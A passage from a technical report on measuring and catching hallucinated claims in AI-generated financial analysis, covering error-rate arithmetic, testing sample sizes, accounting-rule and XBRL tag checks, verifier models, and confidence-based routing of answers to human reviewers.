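| 0.03% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 25.9% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 26.0% | 77.8% |
| 2% | 18.3% | 70.2% | 99.8% |

The formula also gives the highest error rate a firm can allow for a given target. If a firm wants 99% of its 60-claim answers to be free of errors, it can allow only about one wrong claim in 6,000. For a credit memo with 300 claims, the limit is about one in 30,000.

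Real errors are not independent, however. *AgenticFinBench* reports both rates for each system, along with the average number of claims per answer, so it is possible to compare the formula with what happened:

| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims | Affected answers, by the formula | Affected answers, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 1% | 0.9% |
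| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 56 | 0.40% | 20% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 in its own harness | 73 | 0.45% | 28% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 55% | 41.7% |
| Seed-2.1-pro in Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 65% | 47.0% |

The formula overestimates the share of answers that contain an error for every system except the first, where the numbers are too small to tell. This is partly because it uses the average answer length. Suppose 2% of claims are wrong and every answer has 60 claims. By the formula, 70% of answers contain an error. If half the answers have 10 claims and half have 110, the average is still 60, but only 54% contain an error, because many of the errors fall together in the long answers.

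The rest of the gap comes from clustering, where one mistake, such as a misread unit, causes several wrong claims. If the claims in the 60-claim answer came in 12 groups of five that were always right or wrong together, and 0.5% of claims were still wrong, only about 6% of answers would contain an error instead of 26%, but each affected answer would have at least five. With the same claim-level rate, the share of affected answers can be anywhere from 0.5%, if every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, to 30%, if no answer contains more than one error. A firm therefore has to measure the response-level rate directly.

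Clustering also means that a reviewer who corrects one wrong figure and then approves the document may well leave another in place. Seed-2.1-pro's answers with at least one hallucination had 2.2 on average. The average would have been 1.6 if errors had been independent and answers had been equal in length.

In each of the 18 systems, the worst tenth of the questions accounted for between 38% and 93% of the hallucinated or unverified claims. The highest figures come from systems with few such claims, where some concentration is inevitable. Even so, a firm that can predict which questions are likely to produce errors could cover many of the errors by reviewing a small part of the output.

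### How much testing a low rate needs

A firm that wants to show that its error rate is low can check a random sample of outputs. Finding no errors does not prove that the rate is zero, because a small sample can miss rare errors by chance. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding no errors in *N* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate compatible with finding no errors is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. When that rate is small, it is close to 3/*N*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

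If the firm finds no errors in 300 cases, it can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 cases without an error, and for 0.01% it needs about 30,000. If the sample contains one error, the firm needs about 4,700 cases, rather than 3,000, to show a rate below 0.1%.

Most tests in this field are much too small to demonstrate this. Even if a system made no mistakes on the 230 questions of *AgenticFinBench*, that would show only that its response-level error rate was below about 1.3% on questions of that kind. GPT-6 Astra hallucinated in two of its 230 answers. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in this rate by repeatedly resampling the questions, which gave a range of 0.0% to 2.2%. Resampling tends to make the range too narrow when errors are few, and an exact calculation gives about 0.1% to 3.1%.

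Counting claims instead of answers turns 50 answers with 60 claims each into 3,000 cases, but errors in the same answer tend to occur together, so these claims carry less information than 3,000 claims from different answers. A common correction divides the number of claims by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With *m* = 60 and a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 760 independent ones. If all 3,000 were correct, the firm could show a claim-level error rate below about 0.4%, rather than the 0.1% it could show if the claims were independent. It would learn more from the same number of checks by testing fewer claims in each of many more answers.

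The calculation also assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every error. If the checkers catch only 60%, like the reviewer in the earlier example, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.7%. To show a rate below 1%, the firm would need a sample of about 500 with no errors found. A second independent check of each case would help but roughly double the cost. At $40 per check, the price of a review in the same example, checking 3,000 outputs once costs $120,000.

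The sample also has to match the use. A firm that tests 3,000 simple lookups learns little about how its system handles comparisons or valuations. To show an error rate below 1% for each of five types of task, it needs 300 error-free cases of each type, or 1,500 in total. If it fixes the errors it found and tests the new version on the same questions, the result will overstate how well the system performs on questions it has not seen. Vals AI keeps its 450 test questions private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

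Checking a sample of live output avoids the mismatch between test and use. A firm that checks 50 outputs a day reaches 3,000 in 60 working days. But the result applies to the system used during that period. A new model or harness can change the error rate severalfold, as the three harnesses did for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and developers replace their models quickly. Vals AI's November ranking includes models from OpenAI's GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 series. Unless the firm keeps the same model and harness throughout, it will have to restart much of the count.

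## Checks by rule, calculation and structured data

A rule can expose an error only if the error makes two things disagree, such as a ratio and its inputs or a total and its parts, so an error that leaves everything consistent will pass. The income statement below, for the company in the earlier examples, illustrates both cases. The company's financial year ends in January, and it calls the year to January 2026 "fiscal 2025".

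| $ million | Year to January 2026 | Year to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2,400 | 2,304 |
| Cost of sales | 1,440 | 1,406 |
| Gross profit | 960 | 898 |
| Operating expenses | 648 | 610 |
| Operating income | 312 | 288 |
| of which division A | 180 | 165 |
| of which division B | 82 | 76 |
| of which division C | 50 | 47 |

An analyst asks for the operating margin in fiscal 2025, which is 13.0%. One system takes revenue from the correct column but operating income from the wrong one, and returns 12.0%. Another treats fiscal 2025 as the year that ended in January 2025, takes both figures from the wrong column and returns 12.5%.

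### Letting software do the arithmetic

A language model can write a formula, such as operating income divided by revenue, and leave ordinary software to calculate the result. This helps most when a calculation has several steps. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy fell from 69% with two operations to 11% with six when it worked through problems in words, but stayed at 86% or above when it wrote a program instead.

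Stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to financial calculations with results from Python. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got 29% of 100 calculations right, and GPT-5 got 98% of 50. At a 2% error rate, an agent that calculates 25 margins still has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong, if the errors are independent. Running a formula takes almost no computation, so there is little reason to accept that risk.

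However, software will run whatever formula it is given, right or wrong. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 14 common financial measures, using 95 annual reports from Chinese liquor companies. On measures that combine two financial statements, the open model GPT-oss-120B got 42% right when it reasoned in words and 60% when it wrote code. Python divides correctly, so most of the remaining errors probably came from wrong inputs or formulas. On figures that only had to be looked up, writing code reduced the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, from 93% to 68%. A system built on a small model should therefore use code for calculations but copy single figures directly.

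A firm can prevent wrong formulas by writing the formulas itself. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a system in which fixed software calculates interest, counts days and deducts tax, while the model only plans the steps and writes the answer. This approach works only for measures that someone has defined in advance, and the model can still pick the wrong measure.

Software can also check a ratio in a system's answer. It recalculates the ratio from the inputs the answer cites and allows for rounding, so a stated margin of 13.0% passes if the recalculated figure is between 12.95% and 13.05%. Both wrong answers pass this check because each follows correctly from the inputs it cites.

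Recalculation probably catches few of the errors that agents now make. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, sorted 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. Only two came from faulty arithmetic, a wrong sign or a broken accounting relationship. In 145 cases the evidence was missing, wrong or did not support the claim, and in 32 the agent used the wrong definition, method or interpretation. A language model did the sorting and nobody checked its work, so the counts may be off, but the imbalance is too large for labelling errors to explain.

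### Whether the accounts add up

Accounting identities are relationships that hold in any correct set of accounts. Assets equal liabilities plus equity, and the closing cash in the cash flow statement normally matches the cash on the balance sheet. In an income statement like the one above, gross profit minus operating expenses equals operating income.

This rule catches the 12.0% answer. In the year to January 2026, 960 minus 648 is 312, not 288, and the three divisions' figures also add up to 312. The 12.5% answer passes, because 898 minus 610 is 288 and the divisions' figures for that year also add up to 288. The system can run this check only if it retrieves these extra lines as well as revenue and operating income.

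Panda (2026) tested such rules in *FinVerBench* by planting 1,942 errors, one at a time, in the accounts of 43 large US companies. A set of 15 rules raised no false alarms on the correct accounts but caught only 52.8% of the errors. The rules caught every error in the links between statements, such as a net income that differed between the income statement and the cash flow statement, but only 14% of the errors in comparisons between years. When the rules allowed almost no tolerance, the size of an error hardly mattered. They caught a 0.5% change in a line they covered but missed a 20% change in a line they did not. Allowing differences of up to 5% cut the share caught to 21.5%, so a firm should set the tolerance no wider than rounding requires.

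Panda then extended the set to 30 rules, which caught every error but also flagged every correct set of accounts. The added rules were valid only if the visible lines made up the whole total, and often they did not. For example, the simplified accounts gave Cisco's current assets as $35.0 billion but itemized only cash, receivables and inventory, which came to $18.2 billion. The perfect record of the 15 rules is partly by design, since Panda kept only rules that the correct accounts satisfied.

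Even the rule that segment revenues add up to the company total can fail on real accounts. One of the agents that Guan and colleagues studied had to assess the importance of Caterpillar's Resource Industries segment. It divided the segment's revenue by the company's and got 19.1%, whereas dividing by the combined revenue of all reportable segments gives 17.5%. These percentages imply that the segments' combined revenue was about 9% higher than the company's, probably because segments sell to each other. A simple addition rule would raise a false alarm here, so a firm's rules have to account for differences like this one.

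### Units, signs and periods

If every figure is labelled with its unit, currency, period and company, software can block mismatched calculations, such as dividing euros by dollars. It can also block comparisons between different periods. In the study by Guan and colleagues, one agent compared Walmart in fiscal 2025 with Tesla in fiscal 2024. A simple range test can catch unit errors that leave ratios unchanged. For example, if revenue appears to be 1,000 times last year's, someone has almost certainly mistaken thousands for millions.

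Software that compares only the digits will miss a change reported in the wrong direction, so it needs a separate rule to check the sign. Another agent correctly calculated that Citibank's pension expense would change by −$6 million and then reported a $6 million increase. Zhu and colleagues found the wrong direction in 20 of 350 claims about a rise or fall, even though the size of each change had passed their check against the source.

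The result of a period check depends on where the period labels come from. If software copies the column heading along with each number, the 12.0% answer fails because its two figures come from different years. If the model supplies the labels, it may mark both figures "fiscal 2025", in which case the answer passes. The 12.5% answer passes either way unless the rule includes the company's own name for each year.

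### Matching figures to the tags in company filings

In US filings, companies tag the figures in their annual and quarterly reports in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a format that software can read. These tags do not depend on the language model. Each tag gives a figure's accounting concept, company, period and unit, and the filing also lists which lines add up to which totals.

*VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) uses these tags to check an answer without trusting its inputs. A language model first identifies which measure, period and formula the question calls for. Software then finds the matching tagged figures, takes the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions, and calculates the result. It accepts the answer if it matches this result within rounding and rejects it if it does not. If the software cannot find a figure or a formula, it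 gives no verdict.

On the income statement above, this method would reject the 12.0% answer, because the tagged operating income for the year to January 2026 is 312. It would accept the 12.5% answer if it wrongly matched "fiscal 2025" to the year to January 2025, as the system did, because 288 and 2,304 are the correct tagged figures for that year. Hall and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which their method rejected a correct answer for fiscal 2025 after comparing it with figures for fiscal 2026.

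Hall and colleagues tested the method on 600 questions about totals in company accounts, with answers from several models. The table shows three of them:

| Model that wrote the answers | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 482 | 0 | 35 | 73 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92 | 0 | 455 | 46 | 7 |
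| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 0 | 560 | 37 | 0 |

The method accepted no wrong answers, but it becomes less useful as the model improves. Of the 40 answers from GPT-5.5 that it rejected, 37 were right. If a person reviewed all 40 at the $40 per review assumed earlier, the firm would pay $1,600 to find three errors, or about $530 each. Review at that price is worthwhile if a wrong figure costs the firm $50,000, but not if it costs $500.

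The test was also unusually favourable to the method, because Hall and colleagues built the 600 questions from the same sums, declared in company filings, that the method uses to check the answers. The method was also tested on GPT-5.5's answers to 67 FinanceBench questions, which depend more on definitions. It again accepted no wrong answers, but it gave no verdict on 20 of the 67.

Longer answers are even harder to check. Guan and colleagues combined tag matching with rules for dates, units, arithmetic and definitions, and tested the system on 357 multi-step answers from agents, 190 of which were wrong. It accepted 90 answers, of which 21 (23%) were wrong. Of the 167 right answers, it accepted only 69 (41%), rejected 65 and gave no verdict on 33. The researchers derived the rules from the same 190 errors, so the system might do worse on new ones. A firm could use it to decide which answers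 to review first, but not to release answers without review.

Many documents have no tags to match. *Reclassified to Conform* (2026) notes that the US data leaves out annual reports from before 2009, most forms other than annual and quarterly reports, and reports filed outside the US regulator's system. A small private borrower's accounts would normally have no tags either, so a bank that lends to small businesses cannot rely on this check.

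Companies also make tagging mistakes. *FinAuditing* (2025) includes a test in which a model compares a tagged figure with the value recalculated from the filing's declared sums. A similar test in *Herculean* (2026) also covers sign conventions and whether a total agrees with its segments. A firm can run such checks on a filing before using its tags to check anything else.

### A source for every number

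A system can also block any number that has no source location, such as a line in a filing or a field in a database. Rajpurohit and colleagues' software rejects a draft if it cites a source that does not exist or contains a number missing from the system's own calculations. The model then writes a second draft. If that draft also fails, the software fills in a standard template with the calculated figures.

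This rule blocks invented numbers but not numbers attributed to the wrong company. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, it reported AMD's figures as NVIDIA's because one component had loaded the wrong company's sample file. The answer passed the check because every number had a source and matched the calculations.

The results from Zhu and colleagues described earlier show that current models attach numbers to the wrong thing more often than they copy them incorrectly. On questions about the combined holdings of related investment managers, about 91% of the claims by all three agents matched their source, but fewer than half referred to the right thing.

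The share of errors that software catches also depends on which copy of the source it checks against. Rajpurohit and colleagues changed one figure in the passages that Mistral-7B read. A check against the altered passages caught 35% of the resulting errors, while a check against the originals caught 77%. A firm should therefore compare figures with the original filing rather than the text its system extracted, which may contain a scanning error.

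### Structured data in place of documents

The checks described so far test figures after a model has found them. A firm can also let the model query a database of labelled figures, so that it never has to read a table in a document.

Mansouri, Pilla and colleagues (2026), in *Bypassing Document Ingestion*, connected GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, to financial data from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). The model could call tools that return, for example, a company's income statement or its revenue by segment. The researchers tested it on FinDER, a set of 5,703 questions written for use with company reports. The model correctly answered 69.7% of the 990 questions about company financials and about 50% of the rest.

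The system's highest accuracy was 80.4%, on financial questions that need several calculation steps. This figure covers only the 204 of 277 questions for which the tools returned relevant data, so it represents about 164 correct answers. If the system got the other 73 wrong, its accuracy on all 277 would be 59%.

These scores are probably too high, because GPT-4o mini also marked the answers and was told to accept any that gave even part of the reference data. It marked about 61% of answers as correct even among the financial questions for which the tools did not return clearly relevant data. Mansouri and colleagues did not test a document search on the same questions, so their study cannot show that the database works better.

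The approach fails when the answer is not in a database field. The tools returned relevant data for two-thirds of the financial questions but only 13% of the others, many of which depend on the text of a report. Some questions also don't name a year, because their writers had a single report in mind. The researchers told the model to assume fiscal 2023, which suits this test but would be wrong for most questions an analyst asks today.

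*FinRetrieval* offers a more direct comparison, because the same models answered 500 questions, each with a single figure as the answer, with and without a database. The gap reported earlier, between 90.8% with the database and 19.8% with web search alone, is for Claude Opus 4.5 and is larger than most firms should expect. Its web search returned only short extracts, and the model gave up on 55% of the questions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could open whole pages, and they scored about 70% with web search and about 90% with the database. Even this smaller gap may overstate the database's advantage, since the questions and answers came from the database and the study's authors work for Daloopa, which runs it.

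Of the 46 errors that the best system still made, 29 were about periods and nine came from choosing a similar but wrong measure. Daloopa labels a financial year by the calendar year in which it starts, so the year to March 2023 appears as 2022. An agent that requested data for 2023 got the wrong year's figure, much like the system that answered 12.5%. For companies outside the US, accuracy was 96% when the financial year ended in December and 65% when it ended in March, although only 17 questions involved March year-ends.

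Company forecasts caused a similar problem, because the database files them under the period in which the company announced them. One question asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that the software company Domo gave in March 2021 for the first quarter of its fiscal 2022. The answer was $56.5 million, but a common mistake was to look under the quarter itself and return $60 million, from a later announcement. A check against the database would pass this wrong answer, because the database does contain that figure. The study suggests explaining these conventions in the instructions for the database tools, which would be an easy fix if it works.

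### What rules cannot judge

A written analysis also contains statements that can't be checked against another number. A rule can confirm that a margin rose by 0.5 points but not that it rose "thanks to lower freight costs". In the study by Guan and colleagues, one agent described the 43.3% of Apple's lease obligations due after more than five years as the majority, and inferred that the leases would put little strain on Apple's cash in the short run. A rule could catch the false majority if someone had written one for that kind of error. Whether the inference is right depends on how much is due soon and how much cash Apple has.

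Rules can check only part of a comparison. Software can confirm that two margins are correct and cover the same year, but they may not be comparable if one company counts delivery costs in operating expenses and the other subtracts them from revenue. For a forecast, software can confirm that 5% growth on revenue of $2,400 million gives $2,520 million, but there is no filed figure to compare the result with, and no formula can settle whether 5% is a reasonable assumption.

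Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because there is no statement to test. A credit memo may report the 13.0% margin correctly but leave out that the company's largest loan falls due in March. Guan and colleagues checked whether each answer covered the points the question required, but they needed a language model to list those points.

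## Checking each claim against its source with a second model

A verifier model can check many statements that rules cannot, because it can read both the claim and the source. Suppose a system writes, "Operating margin rose 0.5 points to 13.0% in fiscal 2025, thanks to lower freight costs." If the annual report doesn't mention freight costs, a verifier can flag the explanation.

### From an answer to a verdict

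The software first splits the answer into claims. The sentence above contains three: the margin was 13.0% in fiscal 2025, it rose by 0.5 points, and lower freight costs caused the rise. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so the software adds the company and the year where the sentence leaves them out. If a claim lacks the year, the verifier may match it to another year's figure and accept it.

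The system then labels each claim by type, fetches evidence for it and judges whether the evidence supports it. It releases the supported claims and can correct the others, remove them or pass them to a person.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a system that does this for questions about company filings. It sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently:

| Type | Example | How FinGround checks it |
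|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $2,400 million | Matches the value, unit, period and company to a table cell |
| Temporal | The margin rose in fiscal 2025 | Compares the period with the one in the source |
| Entity | The finance director also runs division C | Matches names to roles |
| Comparative | Revenue grew 4.2% from last year | Recalculates the comparison |
| Regulatory | A named rule requires this disclosure | Looks up the rule in a database |
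| Computational | Operating margin was 13.0% | Rebuilds the formula and recalculates the result |

Computational claims need their own method because a filing may never state a figure such as a margin, which leaves the verifier with no sentence to compare with the claim. FinGround identifies the formula the claim implies from a library of 47, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the figure, allowing a 0.5% difference for rounding. Like the tag-based check described earlier, it finds its own inputs instead of using those in the answer.

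FinGround labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. For the last two, it can search again and rewrite the claim with a citation to the exact table cell. Guo and colleagues examined 300 rewritten claims and found that 93.2% were faithful to the evidence, while 4.1% contained a new error. In one case, the system changed a claimed margin increase of 3.2 points to 1.2, when the correct figure was 1.1.

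For high-stakes uses, the system can remove flagged claims without replacing them, but a false alarm could delete a true warning that a borrower's largest loan falls due in March. For a credit memo, it is probably safer to leave the claim in place, mark it and show a person the conflicting evidence.

### How well FinGround detects errors

Guo and colleagues tested their detector on 1,200 answers containing 4,847 claims. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong claims that the detector flags. F1 combines the two into a score that is high only if both are high.

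| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.1% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| FinGround | 92.7% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Self-RAG | 81.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| CRAG | 80.6% | 74.9% | 77.6% |
| FActScore | 74.2% | 79.3% | 76.7% |
| HHEM | 78.9% | 73.8% | 76.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 69.4% | 76.5% | 72.8% |

FinGround's detector is a small model trained to imitate GPT-4o. It was slightly less accurate than GPT-4o but cost $0.003 per question instead of $0.047. The five detectors below it were not built for finance. When the researchers adapted HHEM and SelfCheckGPT with financial examples, their F1 scores rose by five to seven points but remained at least ten points behind FinGround's. FinGround had 3,200 training examples and the adapted detectors had 1,000 or fewer, so the difference in training data may explain some of the remaining gap.

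Computational claims had the highest error rate in the test, with 28.4% hallucinated, compared with 22.1% of comparisons, 19.7% of plain figures and 8.3% of regulatory claims. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote the answers, so the rate should be much lower for current systems that leave the arithmetic to software. On a sample of 200 computational claims, FActScore, which treats all claims alike, missed 43% of the errors, while FinGround missed none. FinGround did less well across all computational claims, with an F1 of 90.2%.

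Hedged wording, such as "approximately", "roughly" or "may", accounted for 52% of the false alarms. If an answer gives revenue of "roughly $2.4 billion" and the filing gives $2,340 million, the verifier has to decide how much rounding "roughly" allows. A firm could set a rounding rule for such cases, but it should not ban hedging, because "weaker demand may reduce margins" becomes false if the writer drops the "may". Another 31% involved restated figures, where the filings contain both an old and a new value.

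The detector was also weaker on small errors. Recall fell to 71.4% on 50 claims where the wrong value was within 5% of the correct one, such as a margin of 12.5% instead of 13.0%. Numerical tolerance limits caught 89% of these errors but raised the false-alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points.

The test covers only English-language US filings, and both models that wrote the answers came from OpenAI. F1 fell to about 88% on answers from Llama-3-70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o also labelled the detector's training data, which could make the detector look better than it is if it makes the same mistakes as GPT-4o. But financial experts labelled 200 of the test examples without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and F1 against their labels was 90.8%, almost the same as before.

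### Long filings and longer answers

A verifier may have to find the evidence in a long filing. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests this with short passages from US filings, each paired with a question and either a correct or a hallucinated answer. Longer versions surround each passage with more text from filings, up to 30,000 tokens (roughly 20,000 words), and place the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Models without special training had serious trouble detecting hallucinations in the longer versions. Training open models on similar data helped.

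The results depend partly on how the answers were written. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM and found that the hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and the correct ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, while half of the correct answers had 25 or fewer. A rule that accepted every answer under 28 words would therefore accept at least half of the correct answers and none of the hallucinated ones, without checking a filing. A detector trained on this data could learn to judge answers by length, which would be useless in practice.

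Chen and colleagues then generated nine kinds of error and tested a detector based on a language model. It missed 6.8% of numerical errors, 26.4% of unsupported inferences and 38.2% of reasoning errors. So it would be more likely to miss the invented explanation about freight costs than a wrong margin, even though a firm most needs a verifier to check explanations.

The detector's overall accuracy was 80.2%, which is lower than it would have scored by flagging every answer, because about 89% of the answers were wrong. An improved version reached 95.6%, but its instructions included the correct answer, which a firm would not have.

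In a newer test, Guan and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge whole answers. It was far too lenient on the agents' multi-step answers described earlier, accepting 120 of the 190 wrong ones and rejecting only 12 of the right ones. On short questions about totals in company accounts, it was far too strict, rejecting 247 of about 500 right answers. The test used a simple prompt and did not have the model check claims one by one, so a better design might do well on both tasks. Still, a firm cannot assume that a verifier's error rates on one task will hold on another.

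### When errors are rare

Suppose a system writes 10,000 claims and 1% of them, or 100, are wrong. A checker with 90% recall catches 90 errors and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 correct claims. A reviewer therefore receives 288 flags, of which only 90, or 31%, point to a real error.

In general, if *π* is the share of claims that are wrong, *R* is recall and *F* is the false-alarm rate, then

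precision = *πR* / (*πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*).

With the same checker, precision depends heavily on how common errors are:

| Share of claims that are wrong | Flags per 10,000 claims | Flags that are right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,600 | 4,500 | 98% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 1,800 | 92% |
| 5% | 640 | 450 | 70% |
| 1% | 288 | 90 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 209 | 9 | 4% |

Test sets usually contain many errors because researchers need enough of them to measure recall. In FinGround's test, the error rates by type imply that between 17% and 24% of the claims were wrong. At that error rate, its precision of 92.7% implies that it flagged about 2% of correct claims. If 1% of claims were wrong, the same checker's precision would be about 31%. The share of correct claims flagged may also be higher in use. In a four-week trial with 24 analysts, Guo and colleagues observed a false-positive rate of 6.1%. If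 this is the share of correct claims that the system flagged, its precision would be about 13% when 1% of claims are wrong.

Cho and colleagues designed their test so that half of the responses are hallucinated. The open model Llama-3.3-70B had a precision of 67.2% and a recall of 86.4%, which implies it flagged about 42% of the faithful responses. If only 1% of responses were hallucinated, about 2% of those it flagged would be actual hallucinations.

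Some models raise even more false alarms. Panda gave language models a checklist of accounting relationships and asked them to find errors in company accounts. In nine of the 14 completed tests, the model flagged between 95% and 100% of the correct accounts. A firm that tested such a verifier only on accounts with errors would not see these false alarms. One model raised no false alarms and caught every error, but it caught only 79% of errors when the figures were rounded as in published accounts.

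A precision of 31% may still be acceptable. If a reviewer needs two minutes per claim, checking 288 flags takes about 10 hours, while checking all 10,000 claims would take about 330. Correcting all 90 real errors among the flags would reduce the share of wrong claims from 1% to about 0.1%. However, reviewers who find nothing wrong with two flags out of three may start to dismiss them too quickly.

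Reviewers should see the flagged claim and its evidence before the rest of the answer. If each answer has 60 claims and the flags are independent, about 83% of answers contain at least one flag, so a firm that had a person fully review every flagged answer would save little work.

These calculations assume that recall stays at 90%. As the writing model improves, the remaining errors may well be harder to spot, like the near misses on which FinGround's recall fell to 71.4%. The best system in *AgenticFinBench* hallucinated in 0.03% of its claims. If the checker above were used on such a system, about one in 75 of its flags would be right, even if recall stayed at 90%.

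### Whether the verifier and the writer make the same mistakes

The main objection to using a second model is that it may make the same mistakes as the first. Models learn from similar text, so both may read "fiscal 2025" as the year that ended in January 2025. The verifier would then find 288 and 2,304 in the income statement, calculate 12.5% and accept the wrong answer. Tests with planted errors can hide this problem, because the verifier might not have made the planted errors itself.

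Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or underlying design. More accurate models may therefore be less independent as checkers. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), pairs of models judged the same statements, and both accepted 13.3% of the false ones.

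Using a verifier from a different model family helps, but only to some extent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* concludes that it lowers the correlation between the models' errors "but not the blind spot". *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested models that grade work against written criteria and also found correlated errors across vendors. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised grading model. The criteria may partly explain this, since human graders sometimes disagreed about them too.

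Another approach is to use several verifiers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. This is good evidence that a second verifier can catch errors the first one misses, but it doesn't show that their errors are independent. If overlap means the items both models got wrong as a share of those either got wrong, two models with independent errors on 10% of items would overlap by only about 5%.

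The value of a second verifier depends on this correlation. Suppose the second verifier also has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, and a person reviews every claim that either verifier flags. If the verifiers' errors were independent, together they would miss one of the 100 errors in the earlier example. With a correlation of 0.25, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* measured, they would miss about three. The second verifier would then catch about seven errors that the first missed and add about 145 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed error would cost.

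Giving the verifier different evidence is probably more useful than adding another model that reads the same passages. If the search returned last year's report, a verifier that receives the same report will find support for last year's figures. A verifier should at least run its own search. In the trial of FinGround, analysts reported 27 missed hallucinations, just over half of which involved calculations whose inputs were outside the retrieved passages.

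Machine-readable tags in company filings offer evidence that is more independent of the writer's. Hall and colleagues compared their tag-based check with a language-model judge on 600 answers from the open model Qwen3-30B. The judge accepted 87 wrong answers and 166 right ones, while the tag-based check accepted no wrong answers and 304 right ones. The tag-based check also accepted no wrong answers from GPT-5.5 on the 67 FinanceBench questions, while the judge's scores imply that it accepted nine of the ten wrong answers.

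Even the second model can misread "fiscal 2025", but a firm can prevent that mistake by storing each company's fiscal-year names in a table and having ordinary software look them up.

Finally, a firm can have people audit the verifier. They need to check a sample of the claims it accepted as well as those it flagged, without seeing its verdicts, which might influence their own. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) shows what such an audit can find. GPT-5.4 wrote answers about heart disease, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked them against treatment guidelines. Of the 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini flagged, 284 (47%) were real hallucinations. Another 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and GPT-5.4, acting as a second judge, agreed with 113 of those mistaken flags.

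Mistaken flags can also damage an answer if the system acts on them automatically. Masimov and colleagues found 49 real errors among the claims that were still flagged in the final answers, and the correction step had introduced 17 of them. In some cases it had changed a correct claim into a wrong one.

A doctor also reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five errors. The second judge had disputed 11 of these claims, and three of the 11 were wrong, compared with two of the other 89, so disputed claims are a good place to look first. But they were rare, and when the sample is weighted to reflect this, about two-thirds of the estimated missed errors are in claims that both models had accepted. That share is rough because it depends on only two errors, but it shows why a firm cannot limit its audit to disagreements between models.

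Overall, an estimated 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% range of 0.7% to 6.7%. A sample of 100 was enough to find errors at that rate. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 9,712 accepted claims are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would have about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

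## Confidence scores and the choice of which answers a person sees

Rules and verifier models miss some wrong answers, and few firms have enough staff to read every answer that passes these checks. A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, so a firm can use it to decide which answers people read.

### Release, decline or refer

A system can release an answer, decline to give one, or send a draft to a person. Declining, also called abstention, makes sense when the documents do not contain the answer. Guo and colleagues warn against treating a claim as supported merely because the search found nothing about it.

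The simplest way to choose which answers a person sees is to set a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of answers released, and usually lowers the error rate among the released answers.

Suppose a system writes 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. The firm releases the 700 with the highest scores, and 1% of these are wrong. Seven errors get through, and the other 43 are among the 300 answers that people see. The table compares this with two alternatives, assuming as before that reviewers catch 60% of errors and each review costs $40:

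| What people review | Cost | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 answers | $40,000 | 20 |
| The 300 with the lowest scores | $12,000 | 24 |
| 300 chosen at random | $12,000 | 41 |

Reviewing the other 700 answers would cost $28,000 and catch about four more errors, or roughly $6,700 per error, so it makes sense only if a wrong answer costs more than that.

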